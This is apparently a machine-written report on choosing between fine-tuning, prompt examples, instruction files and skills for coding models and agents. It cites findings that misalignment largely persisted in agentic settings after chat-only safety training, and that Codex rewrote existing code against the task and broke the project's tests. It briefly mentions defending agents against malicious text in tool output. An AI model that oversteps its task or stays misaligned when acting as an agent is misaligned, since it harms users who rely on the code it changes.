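A developer should run the same tests on the model before and after fine-tuning. The tests should cover the new task, ordinary programming in other languages, following written instructions, and filling gaps in existing files if the tool will be used for that. Some of the instructions should contradict habits in the training code, such as asking for comments from a model that trained on code without them.

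Tests for broader misbehaviour need questions unrelated to the fine-tuning task, some plain and some written to resemble the training data. The second kind should reuse the training set's system prompt, file headers, output format and common topics. Anyone who receives a fine-tuned model without its training data can only guess at these cues, so a developer who shares a model should also describe the data.

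A test also needs enough answers to catch rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves 0.41% of the time, a test with 100 answers will miss it about two times in three. It takes about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. For an agent that can run commands, the test should also include realistic tasks with tools. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent.

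## Do examples teach the same thing in the prompt and in the weights, and what happens when both are used?

A model often gives the same answer whether it reads a set of examples in its prompt or trains on them, but it doesn't learn quite the same thing from each method. Prompting tends to work better than fine-tuning when there are only a few examples, or when a request requires rearranging or combining the information in them. Fine-tuning gains more from extra examples, as long as later requests resemble the training data. Developers can also combine the methods by fine-tuning a model on prompts that contain examples, though the model may then learn to copy those examples. Many of the controlled experiments use single words, invented facts or artificial languages, so they are only indirect evidence about code.

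### How a model can learn from a prompt

There are several explanations of how a model with frozen weights can learn from examples. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, summarise the main ones. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the examples help the model recognise a task it already knows. If D stands for the demonstrations and τ for a possible task, the model behaves as if it computed

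```
p(y | D, x) = Σ_τ p(τ | D, x) · p(y | τ, x)
```

To use invented numbers, suppose the model at the company that writes `price_parse` initially assigns a 5% probability to the file putting nouns first and 95% to it putting verbs first. If a name like `price_parse` is 50 times as likely in a noun-first file, one demonstration raises the 5% to 72%, and a second raises it to 99%. But if a convention had never appeared in training, its probability would start at zero and no number of demonstrations would raise it. This fits the Gleam experiments, where examples in the prompt prevented few syntax errors. It also fits a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that much of the benefit of examples comes from showing the format and the range of possible answers.

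Copying, unlike recognition, can explain how a model picks up a name that exists only in the prompt, such as the company's function `text_clean`. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more probable. If `parts = text_clean(text)` appears in a demonstration, an induction head can make `text_clean` more probable the next time the model writes `parts =`.

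A further explanation is that the examples act like a small weight update. Imagine a layer whose weight matrix W starts at zero and should turn each input x_i into an output y_i. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate η, changes W by ΔW. For a new input x, the layer then outputs ΔW x:

```
ΔW   = η Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ
ΔW x = η Σ_i y_i (x_i · x)
```

A simplified attention layer can compute the second line without changing any weights. It compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the earlier outputs, weighting each by how well its input matches the new one. Real models use more complicated attention and many layers, so the equivalence is at best approximate. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, note that in-context learning can approximate gradient descent where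 that is the best strategy, but that its behaviour also depends on the model's size and the variety of its training data.

All three processes could operate in the same model, and all differ from fine-tuning, which usually goes through the examples many times. A prompted model can also use all the examples together while it works on a request, whereas a fine-tuned model has only what training stored in its weights.

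### The same examples under both methods

Many early comparisons of fine-tuning and in-context learning were uneven, and some stopped fine-tuning after only a few passes through the data. Mosbach and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. They found that fine-tuning generalised better to data unlike the training set. Ghosh, Das and colleagues got the same result on MNLI in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), but they doubt that it holds generally, because models may have seen the dataset in pretraining and the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data is vague.

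They avoided both problems by inventing languages that consist only of grammar. In one, a rule lets a symbol become either `9 8 7` or `8 7`, and applying many such rules produces a valid string. The test compares valid strings with strings made invalid by random single-token edits. A score of 1 means that the model always assigns the higher probability to the valid string, and 0.5 is chance performance.

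All 18 models scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With at most 32 strings in the prompt, model-family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning also did better for most models when both methods used the same number of strings. When the researchers changed some of the grammar rules after the model had learned the language, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked only for the smallest change.

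This is the non-code experiment closest to learning a new programming language, and its result is consistent with fine-tuning's advantage in Gleam. Prompting did worst when the language used tokens that were rare in pretraining, so it may also do worse on programming languages with unusual symbols. However, the models had at most 13 billion parameters and weren't instruction-tuned, and the strings had no meaning.

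Skianis and Likas varied the number of examples on six simple tasks, such as giving a verb's past tense or adding 7 to a number. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Method | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 77.7% | 85.1% | 89.3% | 89.6% |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 68.1% | 79.5% | 86.3% | 90.5% |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 70.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% | 89.8% |

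Prompting was ahead of fine-tuning by about ten points with four examples. It had almost stopped improving by 16 examples, and fine-tuning caught up at 32. The comparison is slightly biased towards fine-tuning because the researchers used 30 additional labelled items to choose its settings.

With 16 examples, the fine-tuned models gave the same answer as the prompted model on 81% to 83% of the test items. Most of this agreement probably comes from both being right, since the fine-tuned models repeated only 13% to 18% of the prompted model's mistakes. The fine-tuned models also depended heavily on the wording of the request. On five new wordings, their accuracy was between 17% and 30%, compared with 80% for the prompted model, whose examples also used the new wording. A team that fine-tunes on requests with a single wording should therefore test other wordings too.

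### Using the information in a new way

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model could draw unstated conclusions from new information. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash and mostly invented facts. One dataset names fictional celebrities and then describes them, for instance as the director of a particular film. The test gives the description and asks for the name. The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on the same data, because fine-tuning had only trained it to predict the description from the name.

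The gap was smaller in other tests. When the facts belonged to a larger, consistent body of knowledge about categories and their properties, the fine-tuned model got some reversals right. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse on some tests with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. In preliminary experiments, the researchers tried an invented procedure for transforming formulas, which turns 35^x · sin(x) into sin(x) · 35^x + x^35 · meep(x). Prompting generally did better with few examples, but adding more barely changed its results, while fine-tuning kept improving.

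The researchers gave fine-tuning much of this flexibility by putting the training documents in a model's prompt, having it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and adding these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often did better than prompting. These experiments didn't test an equivalent for code, which might be to turn one approved function into several training items, such as writing it, explaining it, fixing a broken version and calling it from another function.

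In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained models on the source code of small invented Python functions, then asked what a function returns for a given input, without showing the code again. Training on the source alone taught the models almost nothing about running it. It worked better when the models had first been trained on the source of other functions together with examples of running them. Qwen3-14B then answered 37% of the questions correctly, and training on one function's source was as effective as training on up to 100 examples of its execution. Models were still more reliable when the source was in the prompt.

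The task was to run programs instead of writing them, but the result fits the earlier finding that training on a library's source code alone doesn't teach a model to use the library. In another of Cook and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o learned new ciphers best from a mix of source code and worked examples. The examples were biased towards certain settings, and the code corrected this by describing the general rule.

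### Writing the effect of examples into the weights

If examples in a prompt act like a small update, researchers should be able to find that update and make it permanent. Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) found that examples shift a model's internal state in nearly the same direction whatever the request. Researchers measure this shift, called a task vector, by subtracting the model's state without the examples from its state with them. Adding the vector to a run without examples reproduces much of their effect.

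Skianis and Likas tested whether a frontier model could write such a change directly into a weaker model's weights, an ability called weight-space programming. They gave each of four editor models, including Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, 16 examples of a task and access to the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The editor could run the small model 50 times but could not train it. The small model then had to do the task with no examples in its prompt.

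The editors' results at first looked as good as fine-tuning, but the editors already knew what an antonym or a past tense is, and in about half of the 69 runs checked, they had added examples of their own. The researchers therefore gave those extra examples to the fine-tuning methods too, and separately repeated the experiment allowing the editors to use only the original 16. The table shows accuracy over all runs, including unfinished ones.

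| Examples available | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Fine-tuning methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 16 and the editors' own | 87.6% | 92.6% | 88.2% to 90.7% |
| Only the 16 | 85.8% | 81.0% | 86.5% to 88.2% |

With only the 16 examples, Gemini stayed close to fine-tuning and Astra fell clearly behind. The researchers tested Claude Fable 5.1 under this rule on only one split of the data, where it scored 79.5%, compared with 85.5% to 87.5% for fine-tuning. The editors had therefore matched fine-tuning partly by adding their own knowledge of the tasks. They would have no such knowledge of a private library.

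In 89 of 138 runs, the editor's main strategy was to insert the task vector, usually without being given any hint that such vectors exist. The most compact edits changed a few units so that they add the vector when the model's internal state matches a stored pattern. A unit adds the whole vector at a full match but only about a hundredth of it at a tenth of a match, so ordinary text is almost unaffected. The pattern usually identified the format of the prompt rather than the task, so two edits for different tasks with the same format tended to break each other, and Fable's edited models averaged only 13% when the format changed to a question and answer.

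Context distillation is a more established way to make the effect of a prompt permanent. The original model, with the examples in its prompt, acts as a teacher. A copy without the examples trains to give each next token the same probability as the teacher does, by reducing

```
Σ_t KL( p_θ(· | D, x, y_<t) ‖ p_θ'(· | x, y_<t) )
```

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Only the copy's weights, θ′, change. Suppose that after reading two demonstrations the teacher starts a function name with `date` 90% of the time and `parse` 10% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on `date_parse` would push the copy's probability of `date` towards 100%, but distillation would push it towards 90%. Distillation also passes on anything else the teacher took from the demonstrations, such as a habit of ignoring bad input.

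On the six word and number tasks, the distilled model scored 88.0% without examples, compared with 89.3% for its teacher and 86.5% for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. A company that sends the same long block of demonstrations with every request could use this method to shorten its prompts. Each answer was only a word or a number, so the experiment is weak evidence that distillation would preserve a whole coding style.

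### Training with examples in the prompt

Adding examples to the prompt can make a model less accurate if it was trained without them. When Skianis and Likas put one example before the request, the accuracy of the edited models fell by 5 to 18 points and recovered only with more examples. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's ability to use examples. The obvious remedy is to train with examples placed alongside the request, leaving the usual fine-tuning loss otherwise unchanged.

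Microsoft has used this method in its system for automating office tasks. Nair and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 68,000 requests, each paired with a workflow in the company's DSL. About 23,000 of the training items also included retrieved examples, a list of the functions needed and a short plan. The table shows results on 1,000 test requests. Similarity measures how closely the sequence of function calls matches the reference, and the last column shows the share of workflows that the compiler couldn't parse.

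| Examples in training | Examples in the request | Similarity | Unparsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.72 | 3.9% |
| Three | None | 0.71 | 1.4% |
| Three | Three | 0.72 | 1.8% |
| Five | None | 0.71 | 1.5% |
| Five | Five | 0.72 | 1.9% |

Training with five examples instead of three made practically no difference. Nair and colleagues report a slight advantage from also including examples in the request, but only the similarity score improved, by 0.01. With those examples, four more workflows per 1,000 failed to parse, and both differences are small enough to be chance. Training with examples had a clearer effect, cutting the share of workflows that failed to parse by more than half even when the request contained no examples. The function lists and plans may explain some of that improvement. Most of the training items had no examples, so the model was also trained to work without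 them.

The fine-tuned model took 1.3 seconds for a typical request, compared with 13 seconds for GPT-4 with retrieved examples, so leaving the examples out made sense for Microsoft. However, training was a weak way to teach the model one customer's preferences from a few examples. Adding 12 examples of the customer's functions to the 68,000 pairs raised similarity on the customer's requests only from 0.06 to 0.07. Expanding the 12 to 64 with paraphrases and the same extra information raised it to 0.53, and marking the customer's requests with a tag raised it to 0.65. The test had only 12 requests, but the pattern makes sense because a dozen examples carry little weight among 68,000, whereas in a prompt they might be the only ones.

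### How a model learns to copy

The choice of examples during training may matter more than their number. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) compared different choices of training examples in four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The tasks were translation, text-to-SQL (turning questions into database queries), and a similar task that turns sentences into formal commands.

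Models fine-tuned with random examples in their prompts learned to ignore them, presumably because the examples rarely helped. Even when a request came with a nearly identical example, the models' accuracy hardly improved, and they did worse than models fine-tuned without examples in both text-to-SQL and translation.

Models trained with the most similar examples used good matches, but in translation they did worse when there was no good match. One model, given a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report, returned word for word the translation of an example about a fire in an Iraqi prison. Models trained this way for text-to-SQL did not have this problem. The researchers attribute this to their small pool of SQL examples, where the "most similar" ones were often not very similar.

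A training item adapted from the study shows why close matches encourage copying:

```sql
-- Retrieved example: Is molecule KAC16 carcinogenic?
SELECT label FROM molecule WHERE molecule_id = 'KAC16'

-- Request: Does molecule TR183 cause cancer?
-- Target program:
SELECT label FROM molecule WHERE molecule_id = 'TR183'
```

The target differs from the example only in the molecule's name. Suppose the model would give `label` a probability of 0.3 without the example and 0.95 with it. Training changes the weights much less for a token that the prompt already makes likely, as with inoculation prompting. The model is then less likely to store the fact that the `label` column records whether a molecule is carcinogenic, because it can do well on thousands of such items by copying the example and replacing the name.

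Now someone asks which elements TR183 contains, and the search again returns the question about KAC16:

```sql
SELECT label FROM molecule WHERE molecule_id = 'TR183'   -- copied
SELECT element FROM atom WHERE molecule_id = 'TR183'     -- correct
```

The copied query is valid and will run, so a syntax check wouldn't catch the mistake.

Malu and colleagues address this by varying how closely the examples match the request. With their standard settings, half of the training items have random examples, a quarter have the examples most similar to the request, and a quarter have one similar example among random ones. In a tenth of the items in the first two groups, a near-duplicate of the request replaces one of the examples. For SQL, a language model makes the near-duplicate by changing constants in the query and writing a new question to match. The KAC16 question was made this way. Neither ignoring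 the examples nor always copying them works well across the whole training set, so the model has to learn which ones are relevant.

In text-to-SQL, this mixture gave the best accuracy at every level of similarity. In translation, it was among the best methods overall. Leaving out the near-duplicates lowered accuracy on requests with very close matches, and leaving out the retrieved examples lowered it on requests with moderately close ones. The items that combine one similar example with random ones may be less important, because in one comparison without near-duplicates, simply mixing items with random examples and items with similar ones worked equally well. All these tests used at most five examples and fairly short outputs, so they don't show how the method would work for whole files of code.

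## Which should a team choose when a coding agent can read its repository and run its tests?

For most teams, the best starting point is a strong model without fine-tuning, working as a coding agent with good tests and a short file of instructions. An agent can find examples in the repository and correct many of its mistakes by running the code, so it depends less on examples in the prompt or in training. Fine-tuning still makes sense for a small model that has to run on the company's own machines or that handles one narrow task very often.

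### What a coding agent does

A coding agent combines a language model with a harness, the software that lets the model read and change files, run commands and search the web. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two common coding agents. The model chooses an action, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's context. This repeats until the model submits its changes.

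Suppose a developer at the company that writes `price_parse` asks an agent for a function that reads dates. The agent might work like this:

1. It searches the repository for `parse` and finds `price_parse` and `flag_parse`.
2. It opens those files and their tests, where it also sees `text_clean` and `InputError`.
3. It writes `date_parse` with a test for bad input, and runs the tests.
4. The new test crashes because `InputError` needs two arguments. The agent reads the error message, corrects the call and runs the tests again.

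The functions the agent finds in the first two steps serve as demonstrations that nobody had to select. The last step corrects an error that a better demonstration or fine-tuning might have prevented. This loop also let agents write Cangjie much better than models that could only search its documentation.

However, running tests helps an agent correct only the errors that the tests detect. The agent could still read "05/12/2026" as May 12 instead of December 5, leave a security hole or copy an old module's coding practices. Ehrenberg (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the benchmark's tasks, but only 15.9% when the score also included design and taste. Claude Fable 5 solved fewer tasks (46.5%) but scored higher on the stricter measure (29.1%).

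### Do instruction files help?

The instruction file that an agent loads at the start of each session is usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, and many of these files include an overview of the code, the commands for running tests and the house style.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written an instruction file for coding agents. Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4% on average, and files written by the agents lowered it by 2%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The agents' files raised the cost per task by 23%.

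The agents did follow the instructions. They ran `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But an overview of the repository didn't help them reach the relevant files in fewer steps, presumably because they could already find those files by searching.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found little effect on correctness. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex with GPT-5.5 went from 58.8% to 56.9%. The files may have made little difference because some failures did not come from missing information. In one of the failures closest to passing, the agent built the required optimisation but made a mistake that no fact about the repository would have prevented. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study would have had only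 a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect, so its null result is more convincing alongside the larger study by Gloaguen and colleagues.

Researchers disagree more about whether a file saves time and tokens. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that a file cut the average running time from 163 to 130 seconds and output tokens by 20%. A file can save time by preventing wasted work. In one of Khatri's repositories, the file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished 23% sooner, though this comes from only five tasks. A file can also slow the agent down by asking for more testing and exploration.

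The most useful instructions seem to be specific ones that an agent couldn't easily infer. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) cites evidence that rules naming concrete commands or paths account for most of the gains from skill files. It also cites a study in which prohibitions helped, but random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones. The content of the rules may therefore not explain that gain.

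Giving a coding agent more kinds of instruction doesn't reliably improve its results. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had agents rebuild five small Python libraries from an instruction file alone. They tested every combination of five kinds of instruction. GPT-5.4 passed all the original tests in 13% of its attempts, and Gemma 4 in none. Agents given all five kinds did not do reliably better than those given fewer.

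A team can test its rules as it would test code. On one benchmark, GPT-5-mini had a pass rate of 46% with rules from RuleEvolve, the automatic method in *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), compared with 31% with rules written by people. It also used almost 40% fewer tokens with the RuleEvolve rules.

### When the file and the code disagree

An agent that reads a repository sees both written rules and existing code that serves as demonstrations, and the two can conflict. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested such conflicts with 40 small Python projects. In each project, the code consistently followed conventions that the instruction file contradicted. For example, the code might use `logging` for messages while the file required `print`. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each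 project.

The new code followed the file in 90.1% of the choices and the existing code in 4.2%, even though a single line in the file contradicted several modules of consistent code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. This is a much stronger result for written rules than the earlier experiment with Gemini, where rules shortened a program more than demonstrations did.

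Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness presenting the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that malicious text in a web page can't take control of an agent. Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instruction file saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, and every run passed its tests. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a direct instruction about the conflict would probably work whatever the cause.

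The sentence could also do harm when a company is moving to a new version of a library, a situation the study didn't cover. The company's instruction file may describe the new calls while most of its code still uses the old ones, and an agent that always follows the code would keep writing the old calls. The file should therefore name any migration in progress and state that its rules override the existing code for that migration.

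### Skill files

A skill is a folder with instructions for one kind of task, such as setting up a database, and often includes scripts or worked examples. It packages few-shot prompting for reuse. The agent sees a short description of each skill and reads the rest when the skill seems relevant.

Two benchmarks give very different impressions of skills:

| Benchmark | Without skills | With skills |
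|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, all 87 tasks | 33.9% | 50.5% |
| SkillsBench, 16 software engineering tasks | 37.6% | 49.2% |
| SWE-Skills-Bench, 980 software tasks | 76.6% | 76.9% |

In *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), experts supplied the skills, and the benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. Its average gain therefore overstates how much a typical skill would help with a typical task. For *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 98 public skills and wrote ten tasks for each. Four skills significantly raised the average share of checks passed, two significantly lowered it, and 92 had no significant effect. Testing 98 useless skills at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five significant results by chance, so some of those six effects may not be real.

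The gain from the best skill looks genuine. The score on its tasks rose from 59.6% to 77.3%, with improvements under all four combinations of agent and model. The tasks called for a particular Go library for reading configuration, and without the skill, half of the runs wrote their own code instead of adding the library. At the other extreme, a skill for asynchronous Python lowered the score by 17 points. Agents copied its templates even where they contradicted the task, for example by putting required files in the wrong place. Demonstrations caused the same kind of copying in much older models.

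Short skills worked best in SkillsBench, where skills of standard length raised scores by 21.5 points and exhaustive ones by 0.7. Skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered the scores of all three agents tested by 8 to 12 points. Irrelevant material can also distract an agent. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) found that skills for web development slightly lowered pass rates and raised token use by 72% to 394%. For some models, an irrelevant skill of the same length caused most of the same drop in pass rates.

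### Training on recorded runs

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to work as an agent. Each training example is then a whole run, containing the task, every command and its result, and the final change. SWE-Gym and SWE-smith were early projects that did this. SWE-smith inserts bugs into a repository until tests fail, has a strong model repair them and keeps the runs that make the tests pass again. *SWE-Next* (2026) similarly trained a model on about 3,700 selected runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini.

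Even a successful run may contain wrong turns, such as a pointless search, and *SWE-Lego* (2026) warns that ordinary fine-tuning could reinforce them.

Several 2026 projects trained open models with 8 or 32 billion weights this way. SWE-Lego and *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) used only supervised training. *SWE-Master* (2026) added reinforcement learning from test results, and *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used 313,000 runs from a much larger open model. The table compares their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, with the score that DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports for Claude Fable 5.

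| Model | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| SWE-Lego, 8B | 42.2% |
| SWE-Lego, 32B | 52.6% |
| SERA, 32B | 54.2% |
| SWE-Master, 32B | 61.4% |
| SWE-HERO, 32B | 62.2% |
| Claude Fable 5, no tuning by the user | 95.0% |

The best of these tuned models is still 33 points behind, and Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable. The comparison shows that a team can rarely catch up by tuning a 32B model itself. It doesn't compare training with no training, because companies like Anthropic and OpenAI also train their own models extensively as agents. Open training sets are also growing beyond what most teams could produce; *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), for example, used about 430,000 runs.

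Specialising in one repository is more realistic, and SERA made it much cheaper by removing the need for tests. A teacher model starts from a random function, changes the code, describes the change, and then tries to reproduce it from the description alone. If the second attempt contains six of the original change's ten lines, the match is 0.6, which is high enough to keep the run when the threshold is 0.5. After training on about 8,000 runs from the web framework Django, at a cost of about $1,300, the small model matched its teacher on Django issues. It did not match the teacher when trained on general data, even with twice as many runs.

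Shen and colleagues suggest that a small specialised model could outperform frontier systems on a company's own code. Their result doesn't establish this, because the model matched its teacher, which is not necessarily the best model available. Django is also public, so the base model had probably seen its code. The model learns to navigate the repository, but because the teacher writes every change, it may learn the teacher's style rather than the developers'.

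### When does fine-tuning pay for itself?

Fine-tuning can save money by making the prompt shorter. If the tuned and untuned models cost the same per token, the number of requests needed to recover the investment is

```
requests = (data cost + training cost) / (extra prompt tokens × token price)
```

Three examples of 530 tokens each would add 1,590 tokens to every prompt. At $8 per million input tokens, the price on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, they would cost 1.27 cents per request. Freire and colleagues generated synthetic exercises for about $125 per domain. With an assumed $25 for training, fine-tuning would cost about $150 and pay for itself after about 11,800 requests.

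Prompt caching changes this considerably, because when many requests begin with the same text, the provider can reuse its earlier processing and charge much less. The table uses Anthropic's prices and OpenAI's rates for Codex. It treats price as the only difference and leaves aside whether a customer can fine-tune the model.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Requests to break even | Cached price | Requests to break even, cached |
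|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | 11,800 | $0.20 | 472,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | 47,200 | $0.10 | 943,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | 943,000 | $0.01 | 9.4 million |

The cached figures slightly understate the cost of prompting because they leave out the charge for storing the text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store it for five minutes. Caching works only for fixed examples, since retrieved ones change from request to request.

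An agent resends its context at every step, but the examples still cost little. Over 40 steps with Fable 5.2, caching the three examples once and reading them back 39 times costs about 2.8 cents. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, a task of about that length cost $1.15 with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Saving prompt tokens is therefore a poor reason to fine-tune a model for agent work.

Hosting adds a cost that doesn't depend on the number of requests. At SERA's figure of $2,000 for 40 days of graphics-card time, one card costs about $50 a day, or $18,000 a year. No longer sending three uncached examples with each request to Fable 5.2 would save that much only at 3,900 requests a day.

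However, the formula leaves out the main potential saving, which comes from replacing an expensive model entirely with a small tuned one. A request containing the examples and another 500 tokens of input, with 500 tokens of output, costs 3.7 cents on Fable 5.2, so one card breaks even at about 1,400 requests a day. The same request costs under a twentieth of a cent on GPT-6 Luna, so the card would need 109,000 requests a day to break even. A team should therefore compare its tuned model with a cheap hosted model as well as the best one, and count failed answers as a cost.

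Retraining a model for each new version of a library repeats part of the original cost. At $50 per card per day, repeating PriCoder's 16 to 28 hours on eight cards would cost $270 to $470, not including testing.

### Who can fine-tune, and what lasts

The strongest models are mostly unavailable for fine-tuning. OpenAI will stop even active customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027. On January 14, it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including all versions that customers have fine-tuned. Microsoft is giving current customers more time to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) on its Foundry blog. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune open-weight models such as Qwen, and nobody can withdraw a copy that a team has downloaded.

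Privacy is often a better reason than cost to use an open model. Tao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* that privacy and compliance rules limit the use of cloud models on proprietary code. Anthropic, for instance, keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default, with exceptions for some customers. But fine-tuning an open model doesn't by itself keep code private. If another model writes the training examples, it has to run locally too, because using a hosted model would send the company's code out.

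A team that replaces its base model loses its fine-tuning, because a LoRA correction fits the particular matrices it was trained with and can't simply be moved to a different model. Models improve quickly. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 32.4% and Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%. A team that stays on an old model to keep its fine-tuning may therefore lose more performance than the fine-tuning added.

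A team can reuse its training examples, tests and written rules with a new model, but their effects may change. Han and colleagues found that 40 of their 98 skills switched between helping and hurting when the same model ran in a different harness. Whether a team prompts or trains, the most lasting thing it can build is probably a set of its own tasks with good tests.

### Choosing by situation

No study has compared all these options in a current agent, so the table combines results from different models and tasks. Each recommendation is a starting point to test on the team's own work.

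| Situation | Where to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common language | An untuned frontier agent and a short instruction file | The model already knows the language, and the best tuned 32B model above is 33 points behind Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified. |
| Unseen language | An agent with the full manual, working programs and a compiler. If it still fails, or code must stay in-house, train an open model on whole files or tested programs. | Running code added 20 points for Qwen3-Max in Cangjie. Training helped small models far more than examples did in Gleam. |
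| Private library | An agent that can search the documentation and existing calls, then run tests. Fine-tune if only a small local model is allowed. | Existing calls show how functions fit together. With the same small model, training beat four retrieved examples, but an agent can look for more. |
| Changing API | Current signatures and examples, plus an explicit note about the migration | A team can update documentation in minutes, while trained weights and old code keep suggesting the old calls. |
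| House style | A formatter for layout, and short written rules for the rest. Consider training a local model if there are thousands of consistent examples. | Agents followed written rules in 90% of choices even when the code contradicted them, so the rules must be up to date. |
| High volume | A small tuned model, if the task is narrow and stable and a cheap hosted model with cached examples does worse or costs more | Many requests can cover the fixed costs of training and hosting. Microsoft's tuned model was also ten times as fast as GPT-4 with retrieved examples. |
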